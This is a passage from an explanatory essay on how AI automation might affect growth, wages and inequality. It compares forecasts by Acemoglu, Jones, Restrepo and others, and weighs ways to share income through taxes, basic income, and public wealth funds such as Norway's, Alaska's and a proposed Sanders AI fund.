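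Post-growth economists reply that they want only rich countries to stop pursuing growth, and that meeting people's needs takes fewer resources than is often thought. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated in 2024 that a decent standard of living for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world now uses. Their estimate assumes that countries could redirect production towards those needs, and nobody has shown how to do that on that scale. Poor countries have often grown by selling to rich ones, and if Europe stopped growing, it might buy less from Kenya or Bangladesh.

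China's growth supports the general claim that institutions matter, since it accelerated after the government let families farm their own plots and sell part of the harvest. But the example is uncomfortable for socialists, because the change was away from collective ownership.

Growth and redistribution also solve different problems. Ethiopia could not give all its people a comfortable life by sharing out what it produces now. The United States could afford to keep child poverty as low as it was in 2021, but Congress chose not to.

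### Common ownership of automated production

The British writer Aaron Bastani wants people to have more than just enough. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he argues that automation, solar power, gene editing and asteroid mining could make most necessities extremely cheap. He draws on Marx's idea that machines could reduce necessary labour to very little. But companies cannot make much money from goods that cost almost nothing to produce and that anyone can copy, so they use patents and monopolies to keep those goods scarce. Bastani therefore thinks that abundance will reach everyone only if profit no longer determines who gets it.

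He proposes that public bodies and worker-owned firms supply free housing, transport, healthcare, education and information. The clerk would not need to earn her rent or keep a job for its health insurance. Free housing would also protect her better than cash if landlords responded to a basic income by raising rents. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund is far more modest, since it would give citizens a share of the profits but leave companies in control of the machines.

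In the classic objection to a planned economy, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that producers learn from prices what people want and how scarce each material is. Without prices, a planner would not know whether to use steel for trams or hospital beds. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might solve this problem by working out what people need and the least wasteful way to provide it, leaving citizens to vote on the options.

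AI could do the calculations, but Hayek's main concern was where the information would come from. When a clerk pays more for a flat near her father, she shows how much living near him matters to her by giving up something else. If flats were free and people only had to say how much they wanted one, everyone would have reason to exaggerate.

A better socialist reply is that common ownership does not require central planning. The Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor, which sells its oil at market prices. Publicly owned AI companies could also sell their services at market prices, and the government could spend the profits on housing and healthcare.

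But the Saudi state also owns most of its oil company, and a government funded by AI profits could become as independent of its citizens as Drago and Laine fear. Common ownership would free the clerk only if she and other citizens could remove the people in charge.

### The work that nobody pays for

Feminist critics object that writing about automation usually focuses on factories and offices and leaves out the home. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework a day, and that women do about three quarters of it. If machines took over all paid work, a woman's family might still expect her to look after her father, and she would find it harder to refuse without a job.

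The sociologist Joann Vanek found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although by then many had washing machines and vacuum cleaners. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained that families came to expect cleaner clothes and homes, while servants and commercial laundries disappeared. Public ownership did not free women from housework either. Most Soviet women had full-time jobs in state enterprises and still did most of the housework.

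Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek, who also want a society with much less work, take up this objection in *After Work* (2023). They would reduce housework partly by sharing it outside the family, for instance through public childcare and communal kitchens. The clerk's father could have paid carers, with machines to lift him and do his laundry. But he might still want his daughter to look after him. If she refuses, a public service can make sure he is cared for, but it cannot stop her relatives from blaming her.

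This objection also applies to pro-worker AI, which raises the value of skills that employers pay for but doesn't help a woman who spends the day caring for a parent. The objection applies less to the post-growth proposal, because a job guarantee could pay people for some of this care.

### Where the three part

Suppose a company develops software that can do a clerk's whole job. Acemoglu and Johnson would prefer a tool that made the clerk more valuable, and they want taxes and bargaining rights that encourage companies to build such tools. Bastani would welcome the software if the public owned it and the clerk could live well without the job. O'Neill and colleagues would want AI to take over the dull parts of her work, but would ask how much energy it used and what she would do instead.

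These answers lead to different laws. A tax that discouraged automation would preserve jobs that Bastani wants to abolish, and a cap on computing power would limit the abundance he wants to share. Acemoglu and Johnson would keep private companies and make them compete, but O'Neill and colleagues consider that competition dangerous.

The two approaches would also leave workers with different amounts of power. Acemoglu and Johnson's keeps employers dependent on people, so workers could still strike. In Bastani's society a strike would achieve little, and workers would have to rely on their votes. Anyone who wants common ownership therefore has reason to secure it while workers can still stop production. But companies are already automating, and political change may come too late for the workers they displace. In Britain, most of the weavers who lost their living to the power loom died before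 working men got the vote.

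## Whether AI could produce enough, and what would happen to wages

Ownership of automated production matters more if output is large, and forecasts of how much AI will add to output differ enormously. In Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), Nick Bloom of Stanford University contrasts Amodei, who projects growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, with Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.5 per cent in total over a decade. Ten years of growth at Amodei's rates would multiply output by 2.6 to 6.2. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply it by 1.22, and Acemoglu's estimate would barely change that.

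### Where one per cent comes from

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. AI could help with about a fifth of the work in the American economy, but he expects companies to find this profitable in less than a quarter of cases within the ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work. In early experiments AI cut labour costs by about 27 per cent, and since labour is only about half the cost of a task, the total saving is about 14.4 per cent.

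He lowers the figure to about 0.55 per cent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Companies would also invest more, so GDP would rise by 1 or 1.5 per cent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports.

Both numbers in the multiplication could be much larger. If AI affected half of all work and halved its cost, the same method would give 25 per cent. Acemoglu conceded in Fortune (2024) that AI models might soon do "much more than the 4.6%", but he thought this unlikely, partly because so few companies were using them.

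adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares his estimate of about 0.06 percentage points a year with Anthropic's, which is 0.7 to 1.8 points. Anthropic used the same method with data on what people do with its model Claude. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without help, which could easily overstate the saving, and the company has an interest in a high number. But even 1.8 extra points a year would come nowhere near Amodei's forecast.

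The larger disagreement is about which effects of AI to count. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's list of four ways AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping workers with the tasks they keep, improving machines that already do a task, and creating new tasks. Acemoglu's figure comes mainly from savings on tasks people do now. He also assumes that AI will not transform science within ten years, whereas Amodei expects fast growth mainly because he thinks it will.

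### Why the slowest work matters

Some economists who take very capable AI seriously still expect modest growth because of bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that stay slow or scarce and so limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 of them a hundred times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 48 minutes, but people still need 20 hours for the rest. The project now takes 20.8 hours, about 4.8 times as fast as before.

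If *s* is the share of the work that AI does and *k* is how many times faster it does that work, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI did 99 hours of a 100-hour project a hundred times faster and the remaining hour took as long as before, the project would take just under two hours, or go about 50 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

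| Share of work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, making it faster adds little to output, and most of the remaining gain comes from giving it more of the work. Khosla forecasts that AI will do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs, which is about 64 per cent of all work. If AI were a hundred times faster than people, that would multiply output by about 2.7. The tenfold output that would make a general income cheap requires AI to do at least 90 per cent of all work.

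The formula assumes that freed workers can move to the jobs that remain. If a billing clerk can't retrain as a nurse, the gain is smaller. The formula also assumes that the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. People might instead buy more of what has become cheap, which would make the gain larger.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls these essential tasks weak links. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of them. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, finds in American history that machines have improved at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. Over 50 years, that makes a machine more than four times as productive relative to a worker as it was at the start. Automation raises growth by moving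 work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

When Jones and Tonetti project this into the future, the gains arrive slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they project output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, a rate that would double output in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which would double output in under three years.

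The history of automation can't settle the disagreement between Amodei and Jones, because companies had to automate one kind of work at a time. A power loom could weave but couldn't learn to keep accounts, whereas a general AI system might learn many of the remaining tasks in a few years. Amodei can point to how quickly developers fix their models' weaknesses, and Jones can point to AI agents' failures at open-ended research.

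### A model of growth with automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) how the same model can produce either steady growth or an explosion. Producing anything requires many tasks. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. With *K* machines, *L* workers and a general level of technology *A*, output is

*Y* = *A* [β(*K*/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(*L*/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

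Here *K*/β is the amount of machinery on each automated task, and *L*/(1 − β) is the amount of labour on each of the others. ρ measures how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If ρ is 1, it can make up for the shortage completely. If ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and a shortage of any one limits total output.

How much output rises depends a good deal on ρ. Suppose unlimited machines can do 80 per cent of tasks. If tasks must come in fixed proportions, output rises fivefold, as in the speed-up table. If ρ is −1, output rises 25-fold, because cheap goods can partly replace scarce ones.

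Automation can also continue for centuries without growth speeding up. If ρ is −1 and companies automate 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at 2 per cent a year and workers keep a constant share of income. Machines do a growing share of tasks, but the tasks left to people become more valuable. This may be why two centuries of automation have not led to explosive growth.

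If machines can do everything, workers are no longer a bottleneck, and output becomes *Y* = *AK*. Suppose a country reinvests a fifth of its output and loses a twentieth of its machines to wear each year. Its growth rate is then 0.2*A* − 0.05, which is 2 per cent if *A* is 0.35, 9 per cent if *A* is 0.7, and 23 per cent if *A* is 1.4. If machines also do the research that raises *A*, output in the model can become infinite in a finite time. That is impossible, so something the model omits, such as land or energy, would become the next bottleneck.

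### How wages rise and then fall

The same model can be used to work out wages in a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, where ρ is −1, *A* is 1, and a machine does exactly as much as a person on any task it can do. Employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output.

| Machines | Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
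| 1,000 | 50% | 364 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 962 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1,099 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 5,525 | 30.5 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10,100 | 1.0 | 1% |

If the number of machines grows tenfold but they can still do only half the tasks, wages more than triple, because the extra machines are complements to the people who do the other half. If machines can then do 90 per cent of tasks, wages fall to 1.2 times their starting level, because workers crowd into the remaining tenth. Another tenfold increase in machines would make that tenth extremely valuable and raise wages to 30.5 times their starting level. Once machines can do every task, wages fall back to where they started, because no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to use a machine instead.

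Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh described this as a race between automation and capital accumulation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually master harder ones. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment, as in the table's fourth row.

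In the scenarios where AGI arrives, wages first rise and then collapse, so a clerk could not conclude from rising pay that her job was safe. AGI takes about 20 years to arrive in one scenario and about five in another. Nobody knows how complex the hardest human tasks are, but the human brain's finite capacity is a reason to expect a limit to their complexity.

### Pay when machines can do every job

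Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Output then becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *C*) + *N*

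*Q* is the total amount of computing power, and *C* is the computing power it would take to replace the people who compete with machines. *A* is now what one unit of computing power produces, and *N* is the output of the supplementary work that people still do. People and machines multiply each other's output before AGI, but afterwards their outputs are only added together, so the economy grows with *Q* whether or not anyone works.

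A person's pay can then be no higher than the cost of the computing power that would replace her. If replacing the clerk took 100 units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce $300 worth of goods a year, she could earn up to $30,000 a year. She would still earn something, because computing power used for her job can't be used for anything else. But her wage would stop growing while output rose, so workers' share of income would shrink towards zero.

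The decline could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. By about 2023 the economy's computers could perform around 10^21, a thousand times as many as in 2007. If that growth continued, they would match all eight billion human brains between 2049 and 2060, and workers could then earn at most half of all income. AI that needed less computing power than a brain to do the same job would make this happen sooner.

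Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they used to, so employers outside would have to pay them at least that much to stay. Some workers' wages could still fall a lot even if the total did not.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to outbid data centres for them. He replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that even if it did not, wages and income from land combined would still rise. But people who own no land would receive none of the income from it.

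How suddenly a worker lost pay would depend on what held automation back. Suppose she sends bills, corrects errors and calms angry patients. If computing power were scarce, companies would first automate the tasks that needed the least computing power, and she would move to the remaining ones. Her pay would dip at times, but total wages would keep rising. Companies would automate her last task only when her wage had risen to the cost of the computing power needed to do it, so she would face no sudden cut. If computing power were plentiful and companies were waiting for better software, a new release could suddenly eliminate the extra pay her skills earn.

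Restrepo doubts that AI would produce an infinite explosion of growth. If ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances, growth still depends on how fast computing power expands. If computing power grew by 20 per cent a year and ideas became harder to find at a plausible rate, automated research would raise growth to about 27 per cent a year. But he takes the growth of computing power as given. If robots built the chip factories, as Altman imagines, more output would lead to more computing power, and growth could keep accelerating until materials or energy ran short.

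### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, it would matter a great deal who they were. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that inequality could then grow without limit. In the past, the accumulation of capital partly limited inequality because machines needed workers. As machines became more numerous, each extra machine earned less and workers earned more. The return on a machine in the second row of the wage table is about a thirtieth of the return in the first. After full automation, the return no longer falls, because new machines need no workers.

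Owners who reinvest most of their income would therefore grow richer faster than everyone else. Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year. A family that reinvests nine tenths of its return grows richer by 9 per cent a year, while one that reinvests half grows richer by 5 per cent. If they start equal, the first family is three times as rich as the second after 30 years and about 42 times as rich after a century. The clerk, with no savings, would start with nothing to reinvest. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because heirs may squander or divide a fortune and governments may tax it.

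Greater inequality would not necessarily make most people poorer. The poorer half of American households own about 2.5 per cent of the country's wealth and receive roughly 13 per cent of its income before tax. If output grew tenfold and all of it went to owners in proportion to their wealth, this half would receive the equivalent of 25 per cent of today's output, nearly double what it gets now. But millions of these households have no savings and would get nothing. Much of the wealth that the others own is in homes and cars, which would earn less than a data centre.

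Poor countries could also lose their usual route to growth. Companies build factories in Bangladesh partly because wages there are low. If robots were cheaper still, companies would have less reason to build there, and people's incomes might depend even more on where they were born.

### What people might still be paid for

Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design and live performance. These jobs might survive because companies would use their computing power for more urgent work. But pay for these jobs would not keep rising, since a company would automate any job whose wage rose above the cost of doing it by machine.

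That limit disappears if customers specifically want a human. Chess programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s, yet people still follow human champions. Some people may always prefer a human priest, judge or nurse. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could overcome most such preferences, and asks whether parents would refuse far better care for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". He is probably right about medicine, but his argument is weaker for friendship, sport and religion, where the human being is part of what people want.

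Even a modest preference for services provided by people could support many jobs in a very rich economy. If output grew tenfold and buyers spent 5 per cent of it on such services, that spending would equal half of today's output, which is not far below what American employers now pay all their workers. Much of this money might go to a few stars, as it does in sport. And if most buyers owned AI companies, workers would earn their living by pleasing these owners, which is the kind of dependence Pettit describes.

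### What would stay scarce

Land is the clearest case, as Altman accepts. If the clerk's income doubled while everyone else bidding for land near her father became ten times richer, she could afford about a fifth as much of it as before.

Energy supply is limited for now by how fast people can build power plants and solar panels, since sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 173,000 terawatts and people use about 20. But if energy use rose by 30 per cent a year along with output, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 35 years. Output could then keep growing at that rate only if production used much less energy per unit or moved into space.

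Positional goods would also stay scarce however rich people became, and so would human attention. The clerk could have an AI tutor for almost nothing, but an hour with a particular teacher would still take an hour of that teacher's time. Such goods might take up a growing share of people's spending as everything else became cheap. A small income could then buy excellent food and medicine but not a home in a popular city.

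### Jobs, companies and finished work

Today's AI provides some evidence about who loses work first and whether bottlenecks slow the gains, but it cannot show what would happen if machines did everything.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen follow the payroll records of millions of American workers and sort their jobs by how much of the work AI can do. In 2025 they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put these young workers' employment 19 per cent below their peers'. They compare workers within the same company, which allows for troubles that affected a whole firm, but they can't exclude every other cause, such as companies moving junior work abroad.

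In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found that chatbots had not changed earnings or hours by more than 1 per cent on average. Their data end in 2024, before companies could use AI agents that work for hours by themselves. Both findings could be true if employers first stop hiring beginners and leave existing staff alone.

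Companies' use of AI is growing faster than its reported effect on their profits. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

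Programming is the best example of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. By the speed-up formula, making one part of a job 2.8 times as fast makes the whole job 1.3 times as fast if that part was about 36 per cent of the work. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and persuade someone to use it. AI may learn to do more of this, so the bottlenecks the study measured may not last.

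### Productivity and the fall in AI shares

If AI is already transforming the economy, output per worker should be rising unusually fast. Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average of 1.4 per cent, according to The Decoder. If AI caused the whole difference, its effect on productivity that year was about 20 times what Acemoglu estimates per year. But The Decoder cautions that the data are noisy, and that spending on data centres may have raised GDP even if AI made nobody more productive.

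The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* finds the evidence for an AI boom thin. The economy grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, but output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, mostly long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson cited fourth-quarter growth of 3.7 per cent, whereas The Economist gives an annual rate of 1.4 per cent, which a government shutdown helped to lower. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks it is too early for the effects of AI agents to appear in the figures. One good year is not enough to refute Acemoglu, who predicts a gain too small to see in annual data, or to confirm Amodei, who predicts a boom that has not begun.

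Investors became less confident in late 2026. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported a "wipeout" on 5 November for companies tied to building AI data centres. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq briefly stood 20 per cent below its recent high on 25 November, amid doubts about whether AI spending would pay off and how companies would finance it as interest rates rose. By 1 December, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had partly recovered but were still about 34 per cent below their October record.

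The fall had several causes that are poor evidence of what AI can do. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) lists a leadership crisis at Nvidia, Democratic gains in the midterm elections, and worries about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another's purchases. Anthropic's shares fell to just under $75 on 25 November and closed above $110 six days later, a much faster change than any likely improvement in its models. The Nasdaq was still up 6.2 per cent for the year on 2 December, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). A longer slump could still delay automation by making data centres harder to finance.

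Interest rates are a better guide to whether investors expect explosive growth. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that people who expected to be much richer soon would save less, while companies would borrow more to build machines, and both would push rates up. On 25 November the American government could borrow for ten years at 4.82 per cent, which suggests that lenders did not expect growth of 20 or 30 per cent within the decade. They could be wrong, as investors often have been about new technology. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the internet continued to spread.

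Share prices are an even poorer guide to how the clerk would live, because they depend on the profits investors expect, and competition could keep profits low while her bills fell.

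## How income could reach people who do not work

A billing clerk who loses her job to software will still need an income, no matter how far the prices of food and electricity fall. The government could tax people who have money and send her some of the revenue. It could also make her a part-owner of the machines, through a public wealth fund (a fund that holds shares or other assets for the public) or an account in her own name. AI companies could promise to give away part of their wealth.

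The clerk would want to know how much each arrangement would pay her and who could stop the payments. How each one would be funded as the labour share falls also matters, because a tax that works well today may raise very little in an economy without wages.

| Source of income | Who pays | Who owns the assets | Who can stop the payments | As the labour share falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | Workers | Private owners | The legislature | Revenue shrinks relative to output |
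| Tax on capital income | Owners of capital | Private owners | The legislature | Revenue grows, if owners can't hide or move their capital |
| Tax on AI use | AI companies and their customers | Private owners | The legislature | Revenue may rise, then fall |
| Public wealth fund | Whoever supplies the shares | The state | The legislature or the fund's board | Payments grow with profits |
| Individual capital account | Whoever makes the deposits | The account holder | Hard for anyone to stop, but she may sell | Payments grow with profits |
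| Company pledge | The company's shareholders | The company or its foundation | The company, unless a contract binds it | Depends on that company's success |

### Taxes when wages shrink

Rich countries get about half their tax revenue from income tax and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a simple model of the economy to compare what governments could tax instead.

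The model separates AI software from the hardware it runs on. A company can copy an AI system onto every available chip, so software soon becomes plentiful while chips and robots stay scarce. As a result, once AI can do all essential work, physical capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. AI software's share may jump at first but then falls towards zero.

Suppose wages take 60 per cent of output today, 30 per cent during a transition and 3 per cent after full automation. Physical capital takes 39, 50 and then 95 per cent, and AI software takes the remaining 1, 20 and 2 per cent. These shares are invented, but they show how differently the revenue from taxes on wages, capital and software would change. A 25 per cent tax on each kind of income would raise the following shares of output.

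| Stage | Tax on wages | Tax on physical capital | Tax on AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Transition | 7.5% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Full automation | 0.8% | 23.8% | 0.5% |

Several economists have proposed a "token tax" on the use of AI models. Growiec and colleagues think it could reduce inequality considerably in the short run, because so few people own AI companies, but they rank it last among the policies they compare for the long run. The tax would also be hard to set. Token prices have fallen so fast that a fixed charge per token, set at 10 per cent of the price in early 2023, would have been 15 times the price by mid-2024. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, but would raise less per token as prices fell.

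The forecast that software will earn almost nothing depends on competition. A monopolist could keep its prices high, and a tax on AI use would then still raise money. The model doesn't specify how much monopoly power companies have.

A tax on consumption might work better during the transition. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whose paper Growiec and colleagues discuss, favour it partly because a constant tax on spending does not discourage people from investing. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax alone would take a larger share of their income. Returning the money in equal payments reverses this. If one person spends $20,000 a year and another spends $200,000, a 20 per cent tax raises $44,000. Each gets $22,000 back, so the first person, who paid $4,000, ends up $18,000 better off. But after full automation, much of the economy's output might go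 into building more machines, which a consumption tax would not cover.

One advantage of taxing land is that nobody can move it abroad. But land and other natural resources currently earn less than 5 per cent of income, so even a 100 per cent tax on that income would raise less than 5 per cent of output. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026, would instead have governments cap the number of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would need a permit before they built anything, so this charge would be harder to evade than a tax on profits.

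A basic income also has to grow with the economy. If it stayed at $15,000 while output per person rose from $75,000 to $750,000, it would fall from 20 per cent of that output to 2 per cent. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their profits. They see an advantage in "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to a share of capital income, because the payment automatically rises with profits.

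In one model, a capital tax that funds a basic income can leave people with the same incomes as a broad distribution of capital, but the two differ in who owns the machines. Under the tax, a few owners still control them and have good reason to hide their profits or campaign against the tax. If people hold shares themselves, nobody has to take money from an owner every year to pay them.

### How large a fund would have to be

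A fund that pays out 5 per cent of its value each year can usually last indefinitely if its investments do reasonably well. At that rate, a $7 trillion fund would pay $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans. Paying each of them $15,000, slightly below the official poverty line for a person living alone, would cost $5.1 trillion a year and require a fund of $102 trillion. All the companies listed on American stock exchanges were worth only about $70 trillion at the end of 2025.

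Growth would help, but slowly at ordinary rates. If the $7 trillion fund grew by 2 per cent a year after making its payments, it would take about 135 years to reach $102 trillion. At 10 per cent it would take 28 years, and at 20 per cent under 15.

If the whole economy grew just as fast, however, the clerk's $15,000 would still be little more than 1 per cent of average output per person, as the $1,000 was at the start. She could buy far more manufactured goods than $1,000 buys today, but she would be no better able to outbid others for a flat near her father.

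To raise her relative income, the fund would have to receive a larger share of output. A falling labour share would provide part of that increase. If wages fell from 60 to 10 per cent of output, capital's share would rise from 40 to 90 per cent, and a fund with the same stake in every company would receive 2.25 times its previous share of output. For the rest of the increase, the fund would have to own larger stakes in companies.

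After tenfold growth, paying everyone today's average income would take a tenth of output. If capital earned 90 per cent of output and companies reinvested half of that and paid out the rest, a citizens' fund would need to own about 22 per cent of the country's capital to cover the payment from its share. That is much more than any democracy has put into such a fund by taxing companies, but less than a government would need to own today to make the same payment.

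### Norway and Alaska

Norway has come closest to building a fund on this scale. Its parliament created an oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $120 trillion.

Norway's central bank manages the fund under rules set by the finance ministry and parliament. The fund invests only abroad, so a collapse in the oil price that hurts the country's main industry does not also wipe out its savings. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected real return, which they now estimate at 3 per cent. That would come to about $10,700 per Norwegian each year.

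This money goes into the Norwegian government's budget, where it pays for about a quarter of spending, rather than to citizens as a dividend. A country can therefore own enormous wealth in common without giving anyone an unconditional income. A Norwegian clerk who lost her job would get good public services and benefits, but the benefits come with conditions, and she could not choose to stop working and live on her share.

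Alaska has paid nearly every resident a small yearly dividend since 1982. The money comes from the Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 by amending the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties. The constitution prevents politicians from spending the fund's principal, but it does not protect the dividend.

For decades, Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was so popular that politicians were afraid to cut it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But the state has no income tax, and it faced a large deficit when oil prices collapsed after 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature and governor could decide each year how much to pay, regardless of the formula in the law.

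Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, and legislators have argued about it every year since. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, an election year with high oil prices, and $1,000 in 2025, when the old formula would have produced well over $3,000. Most of what the state withdraws from the fund now pays for schools, roads and other services.

Alaska offers mixed evidence that voters will defend a payment everyone receives. Alaskans have kept theirs for more than 40 years, even though they often elect opponents of government spending. But they could not protect its size once doing so meant higher taxes or worse schools. People who lived on such a payment would fight harder for it than Alaskans, most of whom have other income. They would also suffer far more if it were cut, so they would have reason to want the amount, or a formula for it,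 in the constitution.

### Half of every AI company

In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders published a bill to build a national fund much faster. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) sets out its terms. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that the tax applied only to those. The fund could not sell its shares or bail out an AI company.

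Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the shares' average market value on dividends for the public and on needs such as housing and health care. Sanders estimated that the dividend would start at about $1,000 per person. To pay that much, the fund would have to be worth about $7 trillion and the AI companies about $14 trillion, even if all the money went on dividends. That is about ten times the value of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.4 trillion at the $83 share price of the stock market offering it completed in November (Anthropic, 2026).

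The money would have to come from dividends, since the fund could not sell its shares. Large American companies pay out a little over 1 per cent of their market value in dividends each year. At 1.2 per cent, the $7 trillion fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $250 per person. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. With half the votes, the government could press profitable ones to pay more, but they would then have less to invest.

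Sanders wants the votes mainly so that a seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could block decisions that threatened widespread job losses. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, also proposes a public wealth fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public the ability to "say no".

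### The state as owner and regulator

Owning half of an industry would give the government a reason to protect it. Suppose a regulator found that the best AI models were dangerous, and that withdrawing them would cut the fund's value by a fifth. Each American would lose about $200 a year, and the president who ordered the withdrawal would have to explain the loss to voters. Oil states face the same conflict when they consider leaving oil in the ground.

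A government could reduce the conflict by holding shares without votes and leaving safety to a separate agency. Norway's fund does something similar, since it normally holds no more than 10 per cent of a company's voting shares and does not try to run companies. But without votes, the public would lose the veto Sanders wants it to have, and it would still have a financial interest in the companies' success.

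Letting the president choose board members is also dangerous, because a president with a loyal Senate could gain great influence over both the country's most powerful AI systems and the agencies that regulate them. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups gives reasons to fear that combination. It would help to give board members longer, staggered terms so that no president could appoint them all. Another remedy would be to spread the voting rights among citizens, who could delegate them to representatives of their choice.

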